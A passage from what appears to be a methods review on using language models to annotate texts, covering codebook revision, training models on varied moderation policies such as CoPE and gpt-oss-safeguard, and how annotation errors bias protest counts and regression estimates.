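| OTHER | 0.429 → 0.535 | 0.456 → 0.509 |
| RIOT | 0.725 → 0.771 | 0.760 → 0.840 |
| ASSASSINATION | 0.746 → 0.779 | 0.685 → 0.688 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 → 0.734 | 0.734 → 0.745 |

The gains for OTHER and RIOT were larger than the margin of error in both models. Gemma's gain on OTHER came entirely from the new OTHER entry, since its score had already reached 0.508 before the assassination rule changed. Llama's average barely changed, partly because its F1 for government attacks on civilians fell from about 0.47 to 0.40.

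Tai and Li's revision dealt with riots quite directly, though they describe the improvement in RIOT as a spillover because they never edited its entry. Their new OTHER entry includes a note that a clash between groups is a riot even if it isn't political. The old OTHER entry's list of five categories also left out RIOT, so someone who read it literally could have put a riot under OTHER.

The label name was part of the problem too. When Tai and Li hid the names and kept the original definitions, Llama's F1 for riots on the development reports rose from 0.667 to 0.804. Llama could apply the definition, but with the name visible it probably relied on the everyday meaning of the word, as Mistral-7B may have done. For OTHER, hiding the name lowered F1 from 0.404 to 0.235. The revised wording then raised it to 0.416, which is good evidence that Llama was using the text of the entry.

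### Faulty labels or an unwritten rule?

Llama also missed more than half of the government attacks on civilians. Tai and Li blamed the reference labels, because annotators had given different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' houses or hideouts. They print six of these reports, three labelled as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed militants. Llama labelled all six as attacks on armed militants.

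The six labels may be more consistent than they look. In all three reports labelled as attacks on militants, the forces struck with helicopters or jets. In the three labelled as attacks on civilians, police or soldiers destroyed buildings, and none of the reports mentions aircraft. A seventh report that Tai and Li quote, in which troops with tanks and artillery destroyed eight houses, also has the civilian label. The annotators may have had a rule about air strikes that the codebook left out.

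Seven hand-picked reports can't establish this, but another of Tai and Li's results supports it. On the same development set, Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned Mistral-7B found 70% of the attacks on civilians, compared with 46% for the much larger Llama with the codebook. If the labels were haphazard, training on them should not have helped so much. The problem may therefore be a missing rule rather than haphazard labels, and a reviewer who reads only five or ten texts could easily confuse the two.

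### Credit for decisions at European summits

Tai and Li's other codebook comes from research on how national leaders present the results of European Union summits. Hunter's doctoral thesis, *Home Style* (2021), contains an earlier version of that research. Hunter divided 414 speeches by leaders of seven countries into 6,012 paragraphs. Coders decided whether each paragraph claimed credit for the speaker's own government, shared credit with the EU or other member states, shifted blame onto them, or was merely descriptive.

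Nicolas Sarkozy remarked that France had called for closer economic policies and that the summit had decided exactly that. Hunter classes the remark as claiming credit, which takes some interpretation because Sarkozy never explicitly took any.

Llama overused the descriptive category, choosing it for 70 of the 172 development texts and mislabeling 29 of those. One clarification in the codebook classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, but guidance elsewhere allowed leaders to take credit for future actions, so a statement could satisfy both rules. Tai and Li added that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor.

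On 321 held-out texts, this raised Llama's F1 for shared credit from 0.589 to 0.653 and its average F1 from 0.651 to 0.679. The margin of error for the gain in the average included zero. It did not help Gemma, whose average fell from 0.658 to 0.654.

Gemma's most prominent errors involved credit that a leader claimed jointly for the home government and the EU. Tai and Li wrote another revision that classed joint credit as shared, and tried it on both models. The table shows the change in average F1.

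| Model | Development texts | Held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.024 | −0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.030 | +0.018 |

Tai and Li conclude from the held-out results that some revisions suit only the model whose errors prompted them. They may be right, but the effect on each model changed direction between the two samples, so chance could account for much of the difference. Under their own scheme, the joint-credit rule looks more like a new substantive rule than a repair, because the codebook did not cover such cases.

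### What trained coders know

The credit-claiming data also give a rough idea of how much coders learn outside the written codebook. According to figures cited by Tai and Li, coders in the original project reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and changes to the codebook, which means they disagreed 22% as much as expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43, which means they disagreed about 57% as much as expected by chance.

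The gap suggests that the coders learned a good deal in training that the codebook leaves out, but the comparison is unreliable. Tai and Li take the lower figure, 0.43, from a later re-annotation study. Their appendix describes a benchmark from that study as a language model's agreement with the original labels, so the 0.43 may not come from human coders. Even if it does, the two groups may have differed in ways other than training. For example, Hunter's coders were native speakers who read the speeches in the original language.

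The NCBI Disease Corpus is a clearer case. It consists of 793 medical abstracts in which annotators marked every mention of a disease. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, explain that two outside terminologies, MeSH and OMIM, determined what counted as a disease. MeSH lists "tumor" as a synonym for a disease term, so the annotators marked it. GPT-4o often skipped it, which is defensible, since a tumour is a physical mass and could count as a sign of disease, and the word's meaning alone doesn't settle the question.

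### Writing the missing knowledge down

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues argue that a model needs written instructions for what human annotators learn from practice texts, so they adapted that training into a loop for revising the guideline. GPT-4o labelled five abstracts, a program listed the differences from the human labels, and GPT-4o then diagnosed the errors and edited the guideline. In another version, a human expert edited it.

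The task was to mark each disease mention and assign it to one of four types. The table shows F1 under three scoring methods, the last of which accepts any overlap with the annotators' marking.

| Guideline in the prompt | Exact words and type | Exact words only | Overlapping words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Original | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Edited by GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
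| Edited by a human expert | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o could find most of the diseases without a guideline, but it lacked the project's conventions about which words to include and which type to choose. The human expert's edits worked better than GPT-4o's only for choosing types, mainly for disease names that modify another noun, as in "APC gene". F1 for that type rose from 0.12 with GPT-4o's edits to 0.51 with the expert's, but F1 for mentions that combine several diseases fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

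In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on three medical datasets. The original guidelines raised F1 by 0.23 to 0.27 on the NCBI corpus, but by only 0.05 to 0.08 on a dataset whose two categories were chemicals and diseases, presumably because those categories need less explanation. Refining the guidelines automatically, using ten abstracts, added only 0.01 to 0.03 when tested on 100 others.

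One refinement shows why the gains were so small. GPT-5 had missed conditions that appear in lists of a patient's features, such as "microcephaly" and "short stature". The refinement added a rule to mark them, and missed mentions of that type in the ten abstracts fell from seven to one. But the model also made a new mistake in a sentence about a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation", apparently by marking the last two words. The annotators had not marked them, although the corpus counts "iron overload" as a disease. No general rule about lists of features could explain that difference. It would make sense if the annotators had been checking terms against a terminology that contains "iron overload" but not "copper accumulation".

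### Sending experts to the disputed cases

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* takes a different approach, which uses disagreement between models to decide what to ask the experts. The study concerns a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. Two education experts had spent six months developing it. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each utterance as

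D = − Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when they all differ. An even split between two labels gives 1 / log₂ 6 ≈ 0.39.

The experts then gave three kinds of help, and GPT 5.6 Sol wrote or revised the codebook entries. The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models label 4,032 other utterances and combining their answers.

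| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Revised by the model alone | 53.1% |
| Experts checked and edited the model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled 120 disputed utterances and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version, after six months | 57.8% |

The model could not repair the codebook alone, probably because it could detect unclear boundaries but not determine where the experts wanted them. Showing the experts its proposals hardly helped. Asking them to judge real cases worked best and took each expert about three hours.

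The study presents this as a way to shorten months of revision to days, which overstates the result. The experts did their three hours of labelling only after finishing their own codebook, by which time each had spent roughly 300 hours on the project, so the labelling drew on everything they had learned. The result is more interesting as evidence that the experts knew things they had not managed to put into their rules, since a codebook based on 120 of their judgements beat their own by seven points.

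Other factors could explain part of the gap. GPT 5.6 Sol may write in a form that suits other models, though its revisions without expert help brought no clear improvement. The experts also never revisited agreed labels, even after changing the codebook, so some reference labels may conflict with their final rules. The result comes from one project and two experts, so we can't tell how far it generalises.

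### Does the concept survive the revision?

All of these methods judge a revised guideline by how well a model then reproduces the existing labels. Tai and Li warn that a higher F1 does not show that a revision is substantively correct. Their revised assassination rule, for example, codes an unexplained body with bullet wounds as OTHER, whereas the original rule counted it as an assassination, so the same reports would produce a lower count of assassinations.

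Tai and Li treat this change as a repair, because the definition of assassination requires deliberate targeting. But the sentence they changed comes directly after one about killings in which people suspect a government agency, so the codebook's authors may have wanted to count such bodies as probable covert killings. The annotators often chose OTHER for these reports, but that doesn't show what the codebook's authors intended.

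Whether the new rule is an improvement therefore depends on the project. It helps researchers who want to extend the existing dataset to later years, because they should match what the annotators did. But a researcher who wants to measure assassinations as the codebook's authors understood them needs to know why those authors included those bodies, which scores can't show.

Automatic refinement is riskier because it relies only on the reference labels. In the NCBI corpus, annotators marked "adenomatous polyposis coli" as a disease mention, following MeSH. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues believe experts would probably label it a gene today. A guideline refined to fit the old labels would turn that dated choice into a rule.

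Tai and Li suggest having people independently apply the original and revised codebooks to see whether the new wording also helps human coders agree, but they did not run this test. It would be a useful check on clarity, but people can agree on a rule that no longer captures the original concept. Someone who knows what the project set out to measure would still have to read the texts whose labels changed and decide whether the new labels are right.

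## Training models to read the guideline they are given

A better codebook helps only if the model uses it. Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one fixed codebook raised accuracy but seldom made the labels depend more on the definitions, because a model that has memorised the right answers can give them without using the definitions. Training requires the model to use the guideline only if the right answer for the same text changes when the guideline changes. Several research teams have built training data on this principle, though few have properly tested whether it works.

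In the formula for Halterman and Keith's fine-tuning, every example for a dataset contained the same codebook C. If each example has its own codebook Cᵢ, the loss becomes

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | Cᵢ, xᵢ; θ)

A model trained with several codebooks may still learn to ignore them. If it trains on Pakistani news reports with the BFRS codebook and on American ones with the Crowd Counting Consortium's, it can use a mention of Karachi to select the labeling pattern it learned for Pakistani reports, without using either codebook. The model needs the codebook only when different codebooks assign different labels to similar texts or define the same label name differently.

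### GoLLIE and the hidden label names

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023), in *GoLLIE*, made an early attempt to train a model to follow the guidelines it is given. Their task was information extraction, in which a model finds phrases in a text and assigns each to a type, such as person or organisation. Datasets define these types differently. For example, one well-known news dataset labels pronouns such as "she" as persons, and another doesn't.

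Sainz and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama, Meta's model for writing computer code, on 12 datasets, mostly of news and medical texts. The prompt gave each category a label name, a definition and a few typical answers, such as "Java" and "Python" for programming languages. To keep the model from recognising a dataset and recalling its labels, they varied the prompts in several ways during training. They then retrained the 7-billion-parameter version, leaving out one type of variation each time, and tested it on datasets from other fields.

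| Device | What it does | Average F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Changes the order of the categories | 55.9 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the definitions | 54.8 |
| Masking | Replaces label names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 | 54.6 |
| Dropout | Removes some categories from the guideline and from the correct answer | 54.0 |
| Typical answers | Shows five examples per category, drawn from a pool of ten | 49.9 |
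| All of these and the definitions | | 42.3 |

With all the devices in place, the model scored 55.3. Removing masking lowered the score by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Masking ought to be the most powerful device, because LABEL_1 can mean a person in one prompt and a disease in another, and only the definition shows which. Dropout had a small but significant effect, although a model can benefit from it just by noticing which categories are listed.

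Masking may have increased adherence despite these results. The test prompts had real label names with the correct definitions, so a model that relied on the names would do well on most texts. To find out what masking taught the model, Sainz and colleagues would have needed to mask or swap the names in the test prompts too.

On new datasets, the 13-point gain over the model trained without guidelines is large. On new texts from the 12 training datasets, the guidelines made no difference (73.0 with them, 73.3 without), as we would expect once a model has learned each dataset's conventions from examples. But some of the gain on new datasets may come from labelled data. Experts wrote guidelines for datasets that had no public ones after looking at annotated texts, and some of the typical answers were frequent ones from a dataset's training texts.

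The definitions worked better for some labels than for others. For "media", which in one dataset means titles of films, books and songs, F1 rose from 13.6 to 69.1. For "political party" it reached only 34.9. The training datasets had labelled parties as organisations, and the model often continued to do so even when the guideline had a separate category for them. Training also led the model to label scientists as persons, although the guideline clearly reserved that label for people who were not scientists.

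The model scored only 3.5 for "time" in the dataset with the "media" label, partly because it did follow the guideline. The guideline included years, and the model labelled them, but the dataset's annotators had not.

Sainz and colleagues also compared their model with GPT-3.5, which scored around 20 on texts about music and politics when prompted with definitions. They take this as a sign that even large models struggle to follow guidelines. But their own model without guidelines scored 56 and 38 on the same texts, so GPT-3.5's main difficulty was probably the extraction task itself.

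### Moderation policies as prompts

Social media companies have a practical reason to want models that follow written rules. According to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), human moderators mostly have no discretion, so companies try to write policies that leave little room for judgement. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled posts rather than from the policy itself, so the company has to retrain it when the policy changes. If a model could apply whatever policy was in its prompt, moderators would only need to edit the policy document.

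General-purpose models already respond to written guidelines to some extent. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Adding the detailed enforcement rules to the prompt roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

An invented example shows what a model can learn from contradictory policies. Policy A bans demeaning generalisations about people based on sex, religion, ethnicity or age. Policy B bans only threats of violence against ethnic and religious groups. Policy C is the same as A but omits age.

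| Post | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old people are all a menace behind the wheel" | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Women are all a menace behind the wheel" | Violation | Allowed | Violation |

Consider the first post under A and B. If a model ignores the policy, it must give "violation" the same probability p both times, and its total loss is

− ln p − ln (1 − p)

The lowest possible value is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, at p = 0.5. A model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero. If the training data contained only policy A, a model could also bring the loss close to zero by memorising that this kind of post is a violation.

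With only policies A and B, though, the model could get all four answers right by learning that A is strict and B is lenient, without checking which groups either policy protects. Once policy C is added, a model that treated it as another strict policy would get five of the six answers right but would wrongly flag the post about old people. To get all six right, the model has to connect that post with the absence of the word "age" from policy C.

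### CoPE's contradictory policies

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on both kinds of contrast. CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 that takes a policy and a post and outputs a one-digit verdict. The policies cover seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each area, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four others ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some areas, they also made three to five variants of each policy, much like policy C, by deleting particular definitions or protected groups. They relabelled the same posts under every variant.

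They produced the labels in several steps:

1. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus reword it without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labelled posts under both wordings.
3. People reviewed only the posts whose two labels differed, and the researchers clarified the policy.
4. They repeated this until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

The method saves a great deal of work, but it has a serious flaw in that it can't catch mistakes SafetyKit makes under both wordings. If SafetyKit used its own idea of hate speech each time, the labels would match, no one would check them, and CoPE would learn the mistakes as correct answers. The researchers say their policies are clear enough for human readers to agree with an F1 of at least 90%, but the procedure they describe measures how consistently a model labels posts under two wordings.

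The test used posts and policy variants that were not in CoPE's training data. The table shows F1 as a percentage. A dash means the researchers left out a model because its categories did not cover the area.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaGuard3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 84 | 84 | 74 | 83 | 82 |
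| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | – | 52 |

CoPE is impressive for its size, but most of the policies it was tested on shared the subjects and format of its training policies. A test policy may often have fallen between two training policies in strictness. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which Chakrabarti and colleagues class as models with predefined policies, scored within two points of CoPE on Ethos. A high score on Ethos therefore requires little use of the policy, although Chakrabarti and colleagues regard CoPE's result there as a sign of strong generalisation to unseen policies.

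The paper also does not isolate the effect of the contradictions. It has no scores for Gemma 2 before training, or for a model trained on the same number of posts under consistent policies. CoPE might have improved mainly because it was trained to label these kinds of content. The claim that contradictory examples make strict adherence the only way to label accurately is also too strong. In areas without the finer variants, a model could still label many posts correctly from a sense of each policy's overall strictness.

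Zhang, Peng and Loftin's paired scoring would be a more direct measure. It gives credit only if a model judges the same post correctly under two policies that require different answers. They list CoPE among recent work on custom criteria and note that evaluations rarely test models this way.

In 2026 Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released a larger successor. Zentropi's model card, *CoPE-B-A4B*, describes the new model as substantially better at following policies, but the 2025 paper it cites for evaluation details reports results for the older model.

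### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for the same purpose, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, both fine-tuned from its general gpt-oss models. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a policy and some content, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict.

OpenAI has disclosed little about the training. It says the models use an approach from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy. It doesn't say how many policies the training included or whether the correct verdict for the same content changed with the policy. Rewarding matches with experts would not by itself require the model to use the policy, for the same reason that ordinary fine-tuning does not.

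The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The other two columns show F1 on public datasets.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
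| gpt-oss-120b (before this training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before this training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

Unlike the CoPE paper, this one compares results before and after training, and training clearly helped. The strict scoring makes the gain look larger than it would for single verdicts. If each item had five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy, and 32.5% to about 80%. OpenAI does not report the actual number of policies. It also does not say whether training included the test policies, so the gain may partly reflect familiarity with OpenAI's own rules.

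OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, much as fine-tuning beat zero-shot prompting in Halterman and Keith's study.

### Unfamiliar rules and deleted rules

The main evaluations of GoLLIE, CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard do not report swapped-label results. Altering the policy is a more natural test for the two moderation systems, CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard, because they usually only judge whether content breaks the rules. CoPE's evaluation included a mild version of this test, using policy variants the model had not seen, and outside researchers have tested gpt-oss-safeguard with harder versions.

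*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first has separate rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions. The third expresses the same kinds of rules through invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about topics such as privacy or fraud. The model must list every broken rule. The score averages the share of lists that are exactly correct with the shares that meet slightly looser standards.

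| Model | How it received the rules | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| | One at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 |
| | One at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 |

Most of gpt-oss-safeguard's collapse on the second policy came from having to work through about 29 interacting rules at once. When the researchers gave it each rule separately, with the relevant parts of the policy, it nearly matched GPT-5.5. Invented concepts still cut both models' scores by more than half. Like placeholder label names, these concepts have no everyday meaning, so the models had to rely on the definitions supplied, which they managed only some of the time.

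Some of the errors may be in the reference answers. Other models wrote the policies and voted on the labels, and human experts agreed with the labels on just over 90% of the cases they reviewed. The benchmark also did not include the original gpt-oss models, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's training helped with unfamiliar rules.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the smaller model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with the original gpt-oss-20b. On policies from 20 categories kept out of the training data for the paper's own system, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 86.7% at its best setting, and the original had 85.9%. The average gap was larger on five established safety benchmarks, 91.2% against 87.7%. OpenAI's training therefore seems to have helped less with new policies than with familiar kinds of harm. However, the test of new policies was fairly easy. WildGuard, an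 older model with fixed categories, scored 77.5% without adapting to the policies, which left little room for better policy-following to raise the score.

DynaGuard-8B, another model trained to apply policies from its prompt, failed most clearly. In Li, Zhao and Xiao's deleted-rule test, it usually still called content unsafe after they removed the rule that the content had broken. When they changed the order of the rules, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7%, the highest of the four models tested, to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, stayed at about 77% when it reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues conclude that training on policies weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. This is possible, but they did not test DynaGuard's base model for comparison.

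Training on edited policies has had somewhat better results for models that also accept images. In the examples shown in *LlavaGuard* (2024), the original model's safety ratings hardly changed with the policy, while the fine-tuned version changed its rating from unsafe to safe when the policy changed. To train *SingGuard* (2026), the Chinese company Ant Group widened or narrowed rules, added exemptions, and worked out the correct label for the same content after each edit. Some unsafe items became safe, some safe ones became unsafe, and others kept their labels, so the model could not succeed by reversing its answer whenever a rule looked unusual.

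On a test with changing rules, SingGuard was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. This is the best evidence here that such training improves adherence to altered policies, but the same team built the test, using methods similar to those behind the training data. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a more demanding design for images. It separates policies related to those in training from definitions the model has never seen, and it scores whether the model judges the same image correctly under two policies that require different verdicts.

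## Effects on research results: counting protests

Researchers want to know how common protests are, or whether protests reduce a government's votes, and rarely care about the label on any single text. They usually calculate the answer as if every label were correct. Random mistakes may partly cancel out in these calculations, but a model that fails to apply part of a definition repeats the same mistake, so its errors are less likely to cancel out.

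Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, imagine a political scientist who studies a semi-autocratic country and theorizes that large, peaceful protests make other people feel safer opposing the government. The definition of a protest therefore has to exclude violence by the protesters. Real codebooks differ on this exclusion. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, doesn't count an event as a protest if its participants engage in violence, while CAMEO treats riots as a type of protest.

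### Correcting a count with human labels

Suppose 20% of the researcher's news reports describe protests as the researcher defines them, and another 5% describe violent events that the definition excludes. A model that ignores the exclusion but makes no other mistakes will label 25% of the reports as protests. Its accuracy is 95%, which would satisfy most researchers, but its count of protests is too high by a quarter.

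The standard remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher uses the difference between their labels and the model's to adjust the figure for the whole collection:

corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is 1 if the model labels text x a protest and 0 if not, and y is the human label. The first term is the average model label over all N texts, and the second is the average difference between human and model labels on the n sampled texts.

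A random sample of 1,000 reports should contain about 200 protests and 50 excluded violent events. The model labels all 250 as protests. People who apply the full definition label 200, so the average difference between their labels and the model's is −0.05, and the corrected share is 20%. But if their definition also lacks the exclusion, they label 250 too, and the share stays at 25% after correction.

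| Human labels used in the correction | Estimated share of protests | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | ±0.8 points |
| Made with the full definition | 20% | ±1.6 points |
| Made without the exclusion | 25% | ±0.8 points |

The margin comes from this formula:

1.96 × √( Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n )

If the model had followed the full definition, the human and model labels would have been identical and the margin would have been ±0.8 points. Because it did not, the corrected estimate is less precise, but the count is no longer distorted. The model is still useful, since 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of ±2.5 points, and the researcher would need about 2,400 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

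The last row is more worrying because the estimate is precise but wrong. The interval runs from about 24% to 26%, while the true value is 20%, and the perfect agreement between people and the model looks reassuring. Correction can fix a failure of adherence, because human labels made with the full definition reveal the model's mistakes, but it cannot fix a failure of definition, because people and the model then make the same mistake.

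Even a successful correction fixes only the total. The 500 violent events still have the wrong label, so the researcher can't use the model's output as a list of protests. The sample must also be random, with known chances of selection. The researcher can't reuse labels from the model's training, because the model will probably agree with people more often on those texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that the corrections can be more efficient when they use the model's probability for each label rather than only its top choice.

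### An incomplete codebook in a simulation

Halterman and Keith simulated what a missing exclusion does to a regression, which here estimates how the vote against the government changes when there is a protest. The simulation contained no real texts and no language model. Each of 10,000 simulated reports had a set of properties, such as whether the event met a basic definition of protest, whether it had enough participants and whether it was violent. The outcome was

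Y = −2 + 1 × protest − 5 × violence + X + random noise

X stands for a background factor such as the vote in an earlier election. Peaceful protests raise the vote against the government by 1, and violent events lower it by 5.

Simulated annotators labelled 1,000 of the reports and always applied their codebook correctly. The simulated model labelled all 10,000 with the same codebook but made random errors. The complete codebook excluded violent events. The incomplete one did not mention violence, so both the annotators and the model counted violent events as protests. Halterman and Keith corrected the results with design-based supervised learning (DSL), a relative of prediction-powered inference that also works for regressions, and repeated the simulation 250 times.

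With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were unbiased however many errors the model made, and fewer errors made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, they were biased even when the model made almost no errors. The paper plots these results, and its equations imply the following average estimates of the effect of a protest:

| Labels in the regression | Complete codebook | Incomplete codebook |
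|---|---|---|
| Perfect application of the codebook, which the correction recovers | +1.29 | −0.54 |
| Model's labels with 10% random errors, uncorrected | +0.76 | −0.36 |

With the incomplete codebook, the researcher would reach the opposite conclusion, that protests help the government. About 500 of the 1,945 reports the model labels as protests describe violent events, and their large negative effect outweighs the positive effect of the rest. The top left figure is 1.29 instead of 1 because the regression has no separate term for violence, so violent events lower the average for reports that aren't protests. The correction removes the bias from the model's labels, but not the bias from leaving violence out of the regression.

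The size of the bias depends on the simulation's questionable assumption that annotators with the incomplete codebook would call every violent event a protest. About 80% of those events do not meet even the basic definition of one. If the annotators had added only the violent events that met every other criterion, about 76 in all, the estimate would have been +0.95, which is still biased but has the right sign.

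The simulated annotators also all treat the codebook's omission of violence in the same way. Real annotators would probably disagree about a violent rally or ask whether it counted, and the researcher would discover the omission. Halterman and Keith suggest that a codebook is complete when two experts using it independently agree almost perfectly, but their own incomplete codebook would pass that test. Their other test would reveal the omission, because it requires a codebook to address every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant.

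They worry that language models make such gaps more likely, since a model will label texts given the word "protest" alone, without asking any questions. One of their examples is an earlier paper of their own on police inaction during communal violence in India. They asked a model whether the police had failed to act or intervene but never defined intervention.

### When the human labels are unreliable

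Human annotators can also break the rules of a complete codebook. Chew and Williams (2026) point out in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that the correction then passes the annotators' bias on to the result. If annotators overlooked the exclusion for half of the violent events, they would label 225 of the 1,000 sampled reports as protests, and the corrected share would be 22.5%.

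Chew and Williams propose that an expert decide the final labels for a random part of the human-labelled sample. The researcher uses the expert's decisions to correct the other human labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the texts the expert had labelled. The method treats the expert procedure's labels as the truth, so it would not correct a faulty definition.

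*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes replacing a trusted set of labels with at least three imperfect sets, for instance from different models. This could save a lot of work when the models make different mistakes. But if all the models counted every violent event as a protest, their labels would not reveal that the guidelines exclude violent events.

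### How often model labels changed a conclusion

Random errors tend to hide real differences, but ignoring a rule can also create false ones. Suppose protests make up 20% of the reports from both the north and the south of a country, and violent events, which the guidelines exclude, make up another 10% in the north and none in the south. A model that ignores the exclusion will label 30% of the northern reports and 20% of the southern reports as protests. With 1,000 reports from each region, that difference is far too large to be due to chance, even though the model labelled 95% of the reports correctly.

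Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, using at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The hypotheses were ones a researcher might plausibly test, not findings from the published studies, and about half compared texts with and without some keyword.

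The researchers ran each comparison with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

| Source of labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
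| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three figures, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. The best models were wrong in nearly a third of cases, and the smallest did hardly better than random labels. Neither high accuracy nor passing Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing annotators guaranteed reliable conclusions. On one task, Baumann and colleagues found a 50% risk despite an F1 of 0.93.

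A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These rates are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations, including some with very weak models. With just the seven best models, the rates of producing a false difference and hiding a real one were still about 70%. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

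The 31% probably overstates how often model labels would seriously mislead a careful researcher. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest when the result was close to the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can turn a "difference" into "no difference" without changing the estimate much. A second team of human coders would also have reversed some of these conclusions. But many errors occurred in results far from the threshold.

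It is also unclear how many of the errors came from models ignoring definitions. Baumann and colleagues based some prompts on the original annotation guidelines, but they did not alter the definitions to see whether the labels changed too. The models they tested are now old, and the newest date from 2025.

The researchers tested DSL and a similar correction method, confidence-driven inference, which learns how much to rely on the model. Both greatly reduced false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

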